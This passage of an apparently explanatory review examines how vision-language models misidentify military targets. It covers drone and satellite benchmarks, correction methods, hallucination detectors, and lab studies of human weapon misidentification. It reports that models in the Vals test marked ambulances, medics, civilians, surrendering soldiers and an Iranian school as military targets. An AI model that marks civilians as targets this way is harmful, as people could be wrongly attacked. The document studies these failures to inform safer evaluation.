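| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% | 66.1% | 30.7% |

Accuracy roughly halved beyond 2,000 metres. The list of labels included "novel" for a vehicle that matched no other label, which gave an uncertain model a partial alternative to guessing. The accuracy figures do not show how many errors were "novel" answers and how many were wrong vehicle names, although naming the wrong vehicle is far more dangerous.

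In another version, the model had no list and could use any name. To score these answers, Ranasinghe and colleagues counted the word that the model used most often for each class as correct. If a model called most personnel carriers "tank", those misclassifications would therefore have counted as correct answers.

The results without a list also follow a pattern that is hard to explain. All 13 models scored between 5.97 and 6.05 percentage points higher on a set of synthetic desert images than on road images. Simulated rain then lowered every model's score by 2.96 to 3.03 points. The desert set has only 200 test images, and the models' accuracy on it ranged from 11% to 64%, so separate measurements should have varied much more. These figures need checking against the raw outputs before anyone relies on them. The fall in accuracy with distance does not follow the same pattern and is expected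 because targets look smaller, so its direction is probably right.

In one of the rain images, GPT-4o misclassified a badly obscured tank as a boat, and its explanation mentioned a curved hull and the water around it. The scene was a simulated desert in the rain, so unless the simulator had drawn standing water, the explanation also contained an object hallucination. Accuracy figures don't capture this second error, which made the wrong label sound better supported.

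### Videos from Ukraine

Game footage and staged photographs are easier test material than much of what a drone records in a war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO looked for ways to find systematic errors in military image classifiers. They cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine.

Alblas and colleagues used a version of CLIP, which picks the label closest to the picture and writes no text, so it cannot invent a description. It correctly labelled 81% of the vehicles in the first video and 88% in the third, but only 45% in the second, where the footage was poor. They had not trained it for this task, although images from these public videos may have been in its original training data.

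Frames from one video share a camera, weather and often the same vehicles. The 289 pictures therefore provide less evidence than 289 separate scenes would, and in some respects they amount to a sample of three. A fourth video could have given a result of 90% or 40%. An average over all the pictures would depend mainly on how many came from the video with the poor result.

Alblas and colleagues then sorted the pictures into groups and gave GPT-5 mini a collage of ten from each group, asking for five words that described what the ten had in common. This was meant to let an engineer read the words for the groups with the most errors and learn what confuses the classifier. For the worst group, which came almost entirely from the second video, GPT-5 mini returned "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". The list left out the low image quality, the obvious reason for the errors.

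In a trial run on photographs of dogs, Alblas and colleagues deliberately blurred some images and blacked out parts of others. GPT-5 mini correctly described one group as cropped and blurred, but also called it "indoor", although a check by eye did not find that the pictures were consistently taken indoors. This is probably an attribute hallucination, and it occurred in a tool meant to find another model's mistakes. The researchers conclude that the method is not ready for fully automatic validation.

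They also suggest that military vehicles might be hard for these models because the web has far fewer pictures of them than of dogs, for example, and shows them in less varied settings. A model may then learn the surroundings as part of the vehicle. If that is right, a civilian truck on a snowy forest road could look more military than the same truck in a car park. They did not test this directly. Doing so would require pictures of the same vehicle against different backgrounds.

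### From vehicles to handheld weapons

A model's scores on vehicles are a poor guide to how well it recognises rifles. In the earlier example, resizing for Gemma 3 shrank a vehicle in a drone frame from 60 pixels to 14. If that vehicle is seven metres long, a one-metre rifle beside it would span only two pixels, too few to tell it from a shovel. Encoding a crop at full resolution would give the rifle about nine pixels. With so little visual evidence, the model's answer would depend heavily on its language prior and on the operator's wording.

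A useful test would include images of the same people holding weapons, holding tools and empty-handed, at several distances. The results would list tools mistaken for weapons separately from rifles hallucinated in empty hands, because a better camera might reduce the first error but not the second.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has published a targeting evaluation that used synthetic social-media data about "personas of interest". Mythos Preview did best on the classification task and Sonnet did worst. Anthropic treats the results as suggestive, partly because the posts contain repetitive and artificial phrasing. The scores do not measure how often the same models would report a weapon that is not in a photograph.

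### The Vals evaluation

Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, on 17 November 2026. Jaff and Ozerov asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), they tested 14 models from eight developers.

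For the drone images, Jaff and Ozerov built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, the battlefield had about 200 camera views from attack, bomber and reconnaissance drones, and an image model made the scenes look more realistic. The models being tested had to mark military targets. Under ordinary instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of responses, Claude Fable 5.2 in 73%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 17% and GPT-6 Astra in 6%.

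NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* points out that Vals measured whether models agreed to pick targets, not whether the targets were correct. These percentages are therefore not error rates, and a model would raise its percentage as much by marking an ambulance as by marking only a real tank.

Many of the marks were clearly wrong. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 separate civilians in one scene. Several models marked surrendering soldiers, and Albeu adds that models also failed to treat journalists in visible press vests as protected. The people and vehicles were all in the pictures, so calling them military targets is misclassification. A box around a surrendering soldier does not show whether the model overlooked his raised hands or registered them and marked him anyway. A test could separate these failures by asking the model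 to describe each person before asking it for targets.

In a second exercise, Vals had models report whether people were visible in drone images, then showed them synthetic images of the aftermath of a strike. The danger here came from correct perception, so more accurate vision would not have prevented it. Kimi K3.1 Pro returned "human below" for an image of people lying on the ground, and its reasoning text had mentioned them. In another run, Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults and two small children, and declined to continue after the simulated strikes had hit them.

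#### Twenty-two marks on one school

The third exercise used real satellite images of Minab, a town in southern Iran where a US strike in February 2026 hit a school beside a military compound. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that each model had 32 trials. Under ordinary instructions, Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military objective in 22 of them, and OpenAI's models never did.

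The images Vals used, from 2024 and 2025, showed a wall between the school and the compound, and one also showed a playground with children. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that models gave either coordinates or bounding boxes, sometimes with a limit of three targets, and that Vals counted the school as marked if a point fell inside the building's outline or a box covered it.

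Marking the school is a misclassification, not an object hallucination, because the building exists. The scoring rule also counts a different mistake, in which a model identifies only the compound as military but draws its box too large and covers the school next door. Counting this mistake makes sense for a safety test, because someone who acted on the box could still hit the school. But separate rates for points and boxes would help to show whether the model had misclassified the school or misplaced the edge of the compound.

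A model with 22 marks in 32 trials has a rate of 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 82%. For a model with no marks, the interval is 0% to about 11%. The two rates clearly differ, but neither is precise. Both intervals also assume that the trials were independent and equally difficult, but Vals varied the image and the form of the answer.

All 32 trials used the same school. More trials there would show how consistently a model treats this site, but not how often it marks schools in general. Minab may be unusually hard because of the compound next door. It may also be unusually familiar to models trained on text from after February 2026, which could include reports of the strike. A broader test would use many schools, some beside military sites and some not, and also count how often each model found the real military buildings.

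OpenAI's zero is especially hard to interpret because a model can avoid marking the school either by recognising that it is civilian or by declining to mark anything. GPT-6 Astra had marked a target in only 6% of its responses to the drone images. Under different instructions that made models more willing to answer, three OpenAI models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times in 32 trials, and Opus 5.5 marked it 23 times. The gap shrank but remained, which suggests that much of OpenAI's better result came from unwillingness to pick targets, and perhaps some from recognising that the school was civilian.

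The same problem affects comparisons over time. Vals found that Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. Because the older model rarely marked any target, it could hardly have marked the school often, however it identified the building. Jaff and Ozerov link the rise to a new version of the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which Anthropic published in January 2026. The timing fits, but much else changes between two models.

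#### What the companies replied

An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the examples were "very clearly" against the company's rules and that the results were not acceptable. The company has banned users for this kind of activity and began work on more safeguards before Vals published its report. Anthropic also argued that the test measures Claude's image recognition, not its competence in a real military operation, and added that current frontier systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it prohibits the use of its public models for violence or unapproved national security purposes and is developing further safeguards against misuse involving drones. A Google spokesperson said its models are not designed for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report but said it rigorously verifies intelligence.

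Anthropic is right that the exercise was very different from a real operation. Vals left out legal checks and human review, and had no access to the versions of these models that some companies supply to governments. But a test of image recognition is relevant to anyone who plans to use the model's marks, because later checks have to catch its errors.

UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that general-purpose models are still too slow, and drones' computers too weak, for the models to be used easily in real-time targeting. Vals sees a more immediate risk that people will use the models to label large amounts of combat video, then train smaller targeting systems on the labels. If a model regularly labelled ambulances as military vehicles, a detector trained on its labels would learn the same error and could keep making it after the model was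 no longer used. The detector would give a score for each ambulance it misidentified, but no explanation.

*Testing the Limits* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that armed forces have adopted large language models much faster than anyone can test them for real-world use. It calls for tests of whether these systems are fit for purpose under real conditions of use, in which most scenes contain no target.

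### When targets are rare

Suppose a drone sends back 1,000 scenes, of which 10 contain an armed person. A model flags 95% of the armed scenes and falsely flags 5% of the others. On average, that produces 9.5 correct alerts and 49.5 false alarms, so only about 16% of its 59 alerts are correct.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

odds that an alert is true = (10 ÷ 990) × (95% ÷ 5%) ≈ 0.19

An alert multiplies the odds that an armed person is present by 19, but those odds start at only 1 to 99. The table keeps the model the same and changes only the number of armed scenes.

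| Armed scenes in 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% |

The first row resembles a balanced benchmark such as POPE. A developer could truthfully report 95% accuracy on such a test, even though five in six alerts would be false for a user watching a quiet road.

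The model in this example is also very good, with a d' of about 3.3, compared with about 2.4 for GPT-4o-mini on DASH-B. With 10 armed scenes in 1,000, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alerts to be true, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be true. To show a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence as before, a developer would need to test the model on about 3,000 separate target-free scenes without a false alarm. The studies by Barkley, Ranasinghe and Alblas all started from pictures of vehicles, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate for target-free scenes.

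False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Augustin and colleagues found that images that fool a model tend to come in groups of similar scenes. Many of the 49.5 false alarms might therefore show the same farmer with the same tool from slightly different angles. A reviewer who recognised the pattern could dismiss them quickly, but one who did not might take the repeated alerts as confirmation.

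A second model that checks each alert can help a lot, but the *Battlefield 6* test is too small to show how much. Suppose a detector searching for tanks has the same rates and sends its 59 alerts to a VLM. If the VLM rejects every false tank and keeps every real one, all the remaining alerts are true. If it accepts 18% of the false ones, which a perfect score on 15 clips cannot rule out, about 9 false alerts remain and only half of all remaining alerts are true. If a damage check then called 60% of the real tanks destroyed, as Gemma3-12B did with working vehicles, only about 4 of the original 10 would reach the operator as live threats.

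## Trials of remedies and error detectors

Judging a remedy requires both the false alarm rate and the rate of missed targets, because a model that never reports a target raises no false alarms. Papers on remedies often emphasise a single overall score, but several publish enough detail to calculate both rates.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding changes how a model picks each word, without any retraining. At every step the program runs the model twice, once with the real image and once with a distorted image or none at all. The second run shows what the model would write with little or no visual evidence, and the program subtracts it. Leng and colleagues published a version called visual contrastive decoding in 2024, which uses a distorted copy of the image:

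new score(y) = (1 + α) × score(y | image) − α × score(y | distorted image)

The scores are the model's outputs before softmax, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the only possible words are "rifle" and "shovel", and α is 1.

| | Real image | Distorted image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rifle" | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2 × 2.5 − 2.4 = 2.6 |
| "shovel" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 |
| Chance of "rifle" | 62% | 80% | 40% |

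Distorting the image lowers the score for "shovel" far more than the score for "rifle", which means the real image supports "shovel". The percentages match the earlier example of a model that gives its visual evidence half the proper weight. Here the subtraction restores the right answer.

If the second run reflects only the language prior, contrastive decoding multiplies the image's evidence by 1 + α in log odds and leaves the prior unchanged. That helps a model that underweights the image, but it makes a model that already weighs the image correctly overweight it. With prior odds of 4 to 1 for a rifle and visual evidence of 3 to 1 against, the right estimate is 57%. Setting α to 1 lowers it to 31%, so the model would leave out a rifle that is probably there. If the image contains no evidence, as with a black frame, both runs give the same scores, so the subtraction changes nothing and can't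 prevent a mirage.

NoLan, the method that Ren and colleagues built on their diagnosis of language priors, leaves the image out of the second run altogether. Its simple version fixes α at 1. The dynamic version sets α separately for each word:

γ = ½[D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)]

α = 0.8 × [tanh(1/γ) + 1]

Here p and q are the word probabilities with and without the image, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When the image barely changes the probabilities, γ is small and α rises towards 1.6, but α falls towards 0.8 when the image changes them a lot. In practice α may not vary much, since at the average divergences Ren and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5-7B, it would be about 1.45 for correct answers and 1.59 for wrong ones.

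NoLan raised accuracy on POPE by up to 8.4 percentage points across the models and datasets in the main test. The table shows the error rates implied by the dynamic version's precision and recall on COCO images when the absent objects asked about were those most plausible in the scene.

| Model | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15% → 9% | 27% → 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14% → 11% | 26% → 19% |
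| InstructBLIP-7B | 27% → 10% | 21% → 26% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 23% → 16% | 24% → 18% |

False alarms and misses both fell in three of the four models. InstructBLIP-7B had the biggest fall in false alarms but missed more real objects. On the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects, raising the correction strength α from 1 to 3 in the simple method cut that model's false alarms from 2.5% to 1.4% but increased its misses from 26% to 31%. The effect on attributes also varied. On a counting test scored out of 200, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 125 to 152, while InstructBLIP-7B fell from 75 to 65. All of these models date from 2023, so the gains may differ in size on current ones.

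Ren and colleagues treat the improvement as further evidence that language priors cause hallucination, but part of it could come simply from favoring the model's most likely words more strongly. In the ordinary condition, the program drew each word at random according to its probability, so a model that assigned the right answer a 70% probability still gave the wrong one 30% of the time. Doubling every score without subtracting anything would raise that 70% to 84%. Contrastive decoding also multiplies the scores, and the model's probabilities did become much more concentrated. It would be fairer to take the most likely word in both conditions and measure how much of the gain remained.

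Ren and colleagues also describe the more concentrated probabilities as a sign of better calibration. More concentrated probabilities indicate higher confidence, which is an improvement only if accuracy rises to match. Applying NoLan would also make spread-out word probabilities, which Sanogo and Ardiccioni use as a warning of error, a weaker signal.

### Training a model to decline

To handle missing and wrong images, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the models in two stages. The first stage adjusts only the connector, bringing each question's representation closer to that of its own image than to those of four wrong images. The second stage trains a small set of added weights in the language model on 3,000 questions. Each question appears with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when given the question's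 own image and decline when given any of the other three.

The recipe was tested on 1,000 new questions with 15 configurations (ten models, some trained more than once from different random seeds). The mirage rate on invalid images fell in every configuration, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to a range of 2.9–18.1%. The table gives the average of four training runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Input | Error | Before | After |
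|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages occur when the model receives a wrong image of the same kind as the right one. This was the worst of the three inputs in all 15 configurations, and the problem was greatest with chest X-rays, which all look much alike. Thermal frames from one drone camera over one stretch of country probably look alike too, though nobody has tested the recipe on them. The recipe may therefore help least with old or misrouted frames. It helps most with black frames, which ordinary software can already catch.

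Models that produced fewer mirages also tended to refuse more valid images. Two training runs of InternVL3-8B differed only in their random seed. One had a mirage rate of 13.5% and refused 6.2% of valid images, while the other had a mirage rate of 2.9% and refused 44.3%. A developer can adjust this balance after training by lowering the score of the word that begins a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut refusals of valid images from 29% to 10% but raised the mirage rate from 6% to 10%.

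When a model needlessly refuses an image that contains a target, the target is missed unless a person checks the image. If a model refuses 15% of 1,000 valid scenes regardless of what they show, and 10 of the scenes contain an armed person, it will refuse about 150 scenes, including one or two with an armed person. Someone would have to look through all 150 to find those one or two.

Ahmed and colleagues also varied the training examples and found that a model learns to decline only for faults like those it has seen. Training on correct and black images eliminated mirages on black images, but the rate on wrong images was still 92%. Replacing the wrong images with unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall mirage rate at 77%. A military developer would therefore need to include old and misrouted frames in the training set. The training remained effective under a leading instruction.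 Telling the standard model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 45% to 90%, but the retrained model's rate rose only from 14% to 16%.

The recipe does not seem to reduce ordinary hallucination about a valid image. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what the image shows, the retrained Qwen model scored 56.7% and the standard one 56.2%.

The success of the training also doesn't confirm the theory behind it. Ahmed and colleagues proved that a model which ignores the image cannot be optimal under one training objective, but the first stage of their recipe uses a different one. When they trained a model with the objective from the proof, its mirage rate stayed close to the original. The first stage alone raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. They acknowledge that their experiments do not establish which part of the model causes it to answer or decline.

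### Predicting an error from internal states

Other methods leave the model as it is and estimate which of its answers are wrong. Papers usually score these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. An AUROC of 0.93 does not mean that the detector catches 93% of errors. If the scores for errors and correct answers are normally distributed with equal spread, then

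AUROC = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d' is the sensitivity defined earlier. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a d' of about 2.1. A detector that good would catch about 67% of errors if it were set to flag 5% of correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would catch about 43%.

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations before a model writes anything. They ran eight open models on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4 mark which answers contained a hallucination. They then trained small classifiers on each model's internal state at the last token of the question. By then the model has processed both the image and the text. On the fifth of the questions held out from training, the AUROC averaged 0.87. It was between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven models and 0.61 for FastVLM.

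The classifiers were better at predicting errors about objects (AUROC 0.88) than about attributes (0.80) or relations between objects (0.71). On questions about video and time, the average was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, which is discouraging for drone footage. Models also got these questions wrong most often (47% of the time, compared with 6% for the easiest kind). A classifier could therefore earn part of its overall score by recognising the kind of question instead of assessing the particular answer. The results fit this explanation, because the AUROC within each of the eight kinds of question was lower than the overall average.

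Huang's review distinguishes between reading a model's internal states and changing them. HALP only reads them, so it shows that the risk of error can be predicted from those states, but not that the model uses that information when it answers.

Kogilathota and colleagues suggest refusing high-risk questions or passing them to a stronger model. Refusing them turns some correct reports into misses. At the 5% setting, a system would discard about one in 20 correct reports of a target, assuming these are no riskier than other correct answers. Passing the questions on avoids these misses if the stronger model answers correctly. HALP also gives one score for the whole question, so an operator can't tell from it which object in a long description is doubtful.

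### Checking each object in a caption

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, score each object mentioned in a finished caption. Their method combines two measures. Visual evidence starts with how well the object's name fits the image and prompt as a whole, then reduces this by up to half if the individual image patches show little sign of the object. Visual reliance compares support from the image with support from the text:

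visual reliance = image support ÷ (image support + text support)

Text support depends on how similar the object's name is to the most closely related words earlier in the caption. In one example, a model captioning a picture of a bathroom mentions toothbrushes that are not there. They fit the scene, but visual reliance is low because much of their support comes from the preceding text. In another, a model wrongly infers skis from a person's poles and movement. Image support is high, but visual evidence is low because nothing in the patches looks specifically like skis.

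VisER's average AUROC was 0.85 on COCO for the four main models and 0.82 for four others, including Qwen2.5-VL. The test covered only whether an object is present, so VisER's accuracy on counts and vehicle condition is unknown.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared VisER with asking the model again whether each object was in the image. They used equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. VisER classified 79% of the objects correctly, compared with 68% for asking again. The other scores they report can be used to separate missed hallucinations from real objects wrongly flagged as hallucinated.

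| Check | Hallucinated objects rejected | Real objects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model again | 39% | 3% |
| VisER | 82% | 25% |

These rates give a d' of about 1.5 for the second question and 1.6 for VisER, so the two methods distinguished real objects from hallucinated ones almost equally well. The main difference was that VisER rejected objects much more readily. A system that deleted every object VisER rejected at this setting would remove most hallucinations but also turn a quarter of the correctly reported objects into misses. For rare targets, the second question loses far fewer real ones, though it leaves 61% of the hallucinations in place.

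VisER also depends only partly on the image. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues replaced the image with a blank one and scored the same objects, its AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 0.86 to 0.71, still well above chance.

An object's position in a caption is one possible signal of hallucination, since hallucinated objects tend to come late. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* tested a detector that used only position, giving later objects a higher risk score and ignoring both the image and the words. Its average AUROC across six models was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the best of seven published detectors.

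To test whether those detectors relied on position, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object and scored it again. They then replaced the same sentences with uninformative text, which removed their meaning but kept the object late in the caption. Position explained 93% of the drop in risk score after the deletion for one attention-based detector and 98% for another, PAS, which Hoang-Xuan and colleagues proposed. For a detector that compares the object word's representation with those of image patches, position explained only about 20%.

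The detectors that relied on position fell to almost chance level when a prompt caused hallucinations to appear earlier in the caption. Military report formats could easily have the same effect. If a template puts threats in the first line, a detector that has learned to treat early words as more reliable will give a hallucinated rifle one of the lowest risk scores in the report.

The study did not include HALP or VisER. HALP cannot use an object's position because it examines the model before the caption is generated. VisER may be partly exposed to the problem, since an object named late in a caption follows more words that could resemble its name, which would lower its grounding score whatever the image showed. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared VisER with the same seven detectors but not with position alone.

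### Blocking questions that the image cannot answer

A mirage detector checks whether the image fits the question and withholds the answer if it does not. Miah and colleagues do this with a separate CLIP encoder, so it works even with commercial models whose internal states are inaccessible. At each layer of the encoder, the program finds the ten image patches most similar to the question. Similarity should rise in the later layers if the image contains what the question is about. The final score combines the overall match between image and question (50%), the patch similarity in the later layers (25%), its gain over the earlier layers (15%) and its slope (10%).

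This check let through 7.5% of all inputs as mirages. Three quarters of the inputs were invalid, so it let through 10% of those. Like Ahmed and colleagues' training, it did worse on wrong images of the same kind (AUROC 0.74) than on wrong images of a different kind (0.91). On one set of chest X-rays it was no better than guessing.

Ahmed and colleagues compared their retrained model with several ways of blocking answers from the standard Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One used SigLIP, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP. Another used a classifier, similar to those in HALP, applied to the model's internal states.

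| Method | Mirages on invalid images | Valid images refused | Valid images answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 2% | 55% |
| Retraining (one run) | 6% | 29% | 45% |
| SigLIP check | 6% | 26% | 38% |
| Internal-state check | 5% | 38% | 40% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7% | 38% | not given |
| Judging the image's relevance first | 1% | 71% | not given |

Every method that cut mirages to 7% or less also refused at least a quarter of the valid images. Retraining kept the most correct answers, perhaps because it can improve an answer, whereas a check can only block one. But the SigLIP check achieved the same mirage rate without changing the VLM, which may matter more to a user who can't retrain it. A low mirage rate can be misleading on its own. The model in the last row refuses 71% of valid images, so it would be useless for finding targets.

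### When a second model repeats the mistake

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The chance that both wrongly report a target is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

The last term is usually higher than the second model's ordinary error rate, because a scene that misleads one model is more likely than average to mislead another. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenes, a model that flagged 95% of the armed scenes and 5% of the others raised 9.5 true and 49.5 false alerts. Suppose a second model checks these alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones.

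| False alarms the second model repeats | False alerts left | True alerts left | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 9.0 | 78% |
| 18% | 8.9 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 85% | 42.1 | 9.0 | 18% |

The first row assumes independent errors. The 18% is how often Qwen2-VL-72B repeated other models' mistakes in Augustin and colleagues' test. The 85% is roughly how often CLIP repeated LLaVA's false alarms in Ren and colleagues' experiment, which is close to the worst case because CLIP is LLaVA's own encoder. None of these figures comes from military images. In all three rows, the check also raises the average number of armed scenes missed from 0.5 to 1.

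Two models with different encoders could still make the same mistakes, such as reporting a rifle at a checkpoint where there is none, if they were trained on the same pictures. The risk is more direct if a developer trains a detector on labels written by a VLM and then uses that VLM to check the detector. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of what the image shows. None of these trials varied the training data that two models share, so the size of this effect is unknown. An experimenter could measure it by training some pairs of detectors on the same pictures and others on separate sets, then comparing how often each pair raises the same false alarms.

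Checks based on different information seem to complement each other. On wrong images of the same kind, Miah and colleagues' CLIP score and the VLM's judgement of whether the image was relevant each had an AUROC of about 0.74. A classifier that combined them with a few simpler signals reached 0.88. For target identification, a thermal camera might add more than a second VLM looking at the same colour frame, because it can help distinguish a vehicle with a warm engine from a cold wreck using information the first model didn't have.

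A system can also run both models on every scene and send disagreements to a person instead of dropping them. If the models err independently at the rates above, they would disagree on about 95 of the 1,000 scenes. On average, only one of those would contain an armed person, so the reviewer would have to dismiss about 94 false alarms to find the target that one of the models had missed.

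## Laboratory studies of people who see weapons under stress

Human reviewers can catch a model's false alarm only if they see the image more accurately than the model did, but people also mistake harmless objects for weapons. Psychologists began to measure this error closely in the early 2000s, after American police had shot several unarmed Black men. In 1999, four officers in New York killed one of these men, Amadou Diallo, as he reached into his pocket. Many of the experiments therefore vary the race of the person in the picture, which creates an expectation unrelated to what the person is holding.

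The main tasks always show either a gun or a harmless object, such as a wallet or a tool, so a participant who wrongly reports a gun has usually misclassified a real object. These tasks provide little evidence of how often people see a gun in an empty hand.

### Guns and tools at a glance

Keith Payne introduced the weapon identification task in 2001. In *Mental control and visual illusions*, Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby (2005) used a version in which a Black or White face appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a gun or a hand tool for 100 milliseconds. A pattern of dots then covered the object. Participants pressed one key for "gun" and another for "tool", and a red X appeared if they took longer than half a second. The instructions described the face only as a signal that the object was coming. The table shows the error rates of 33 students, all White or Asian American, over 192 trials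 each.

| Face shown first | Tool called a gun | Gun called a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11% | 6% |
| White | 9% | 8% |

These rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 2.8 after either a Black or a White face. The bias (c) is about −0.16 after a Black face and −0.03 after a White one, so Black faces made students more inclined to answer "gun" than White faces did, but no worse at telling guns from tools.

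Payne and colleagues separated the two influences with another method, called process dissociation. It assumes that a participant identifies the object with probability D. When that fails, the participant answers "gun" with probability A, whatever the object is:

P("gun" | gun shown) = D + A(1 − D)

P("gun" | tool shown) = A(1 − D)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives D, which was 0.83 (0.94 − 0.11) after a Black face and also 0.83 after a White face. A averaged 0.63 after a Black face and 0.48 after a White one. On this account, expectation decided the answer in only 17% of trials, so the effect on errors was small.

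The formula also shows why time pressure matters. If D fell to 0.5 and the expectation, A, stayed the same, students would call 32% of tools guns after a Black face and 24% after a White one. The gap would grow from under 3 percentage points to 7.5. *Best laid plans* (Payne, Lambert and Jacoby, 2002) found this pattern when participants had to answer faster. Stereotypes influenced their answers more because they were worse at telling the objects apart.

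### Shoot or don't shoot

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) built a simple video game that was closer to an armed encounter. Photographs of places such as train stations and parks appeared one after another, until a man appeared in one of them holding a gun, can, camera, phone or wallet. Players pressed "shoot" if he was armed and "don't shoot" if he was not.

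Shooting an armed man earned 10 points and failing to shoot him cost 40. Leaving an unarmed man alone earned 5 points and shooting him cost 20. Half the men were armed, so these rewards favour shooting. A player with probability p that the man has a gun should shoot when

10p − 20(1 − p) > −40p + 5(1 − p)

which means whenever p is above one third.

With 850 milliseconds to answer, students made few mistakes, and race mainly affected their speed. They shot armed Black men faster than armed White men and took longer to decide against shooting unarmed Black men. When Correll and colleagues cut the limit to 630 milliseconds and paid a new group of students according to their points, the effect of race shifted from speed to errors.

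| Man in the picture | Unarmed but shot | Armed but not shot |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16% | 7% |
| White | 12% | 12% |

Sensitivity was almost identical, with a d' of 2.48 for Black targets and 2.47 for White ones. The criterion, c, was −0.24 for Black targets and +0.03 for White ones. For a player with this sensitivity, the most profitable c under the point system is about −0.28. The students' threshold for Black men was close to this value, while their threshold for White men was too cautious. The point system was the same for Black and White targets, so it cannot explain the difference.

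These figures leave out six pictures that caused unusually many errors. In one, more than 90% of the players shot an unarmed Black man. In another, a man had a stripe on his shorts that could pass for a gun because of where his arm was. With all the pictures included, the difference in how often players shot unarmed Black and White men was no longer statistically significant, though the overall pattern remained. Excluding such pictures is reasonable when measuring racial bias, but they are some of the most interesting ones for target identification because they show that a few misleading images can produce many false alarms in people too.

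Later experiments in the same paper found that the bias did not depend on players' personal prejudice. It was larger among those who thought American culture portrays Black people as violent, and about equal in Black and White members of the public. This fits the idea that players were using a learned association, whether or not they believed it.

### Police officers and civilians

Police officers practise this decision, so they might make it better than students do. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007) gave a 100-trial version of the game, with the 850-millisecond limit, to 124 Denver officers, 127 Denver civilians and 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar.

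| Group | d', Black targets | d', White targets | c, Black targets | c, White targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers from 14 states | 3.42 | 3.43 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Denver officers | 3.54 | 3.50 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Denver civilians | 3.12 | 3.24 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

Both groups of officers were better than the civilians at telling guns from other objects. The averages correspond to civilians shooting about 7% of unarmed Black men and 5.5% of unarmed White men, and officers shooting about 4% of both.

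The evidence is weaker than Correll and colleagues suggest when they conclude that civilians set a lower threshold for Black targets and that officers do not. Civilians showed a clear racial gap in the threshold, c, and the officers from 14 states showed none. The Denver officers were in between, with a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. But a test of whether the size of the gap varied across the three groups gave a p-value of 0.16, so chance could fairly easily have produced the variation. The evidence that the groups differ in sensitivity is much stronger.

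In a second comparison of Denver officers and civilians, both groups did much worse. Sensitivity fell to between 2.2 and 2.4 for the officers and to about 1.4 for the civilians. These values correspond to shooting about 15% of unarmed men for the officers and about a third for the civilians. Again, only the civilians had a reliably lower threshold for shooting Black targets.

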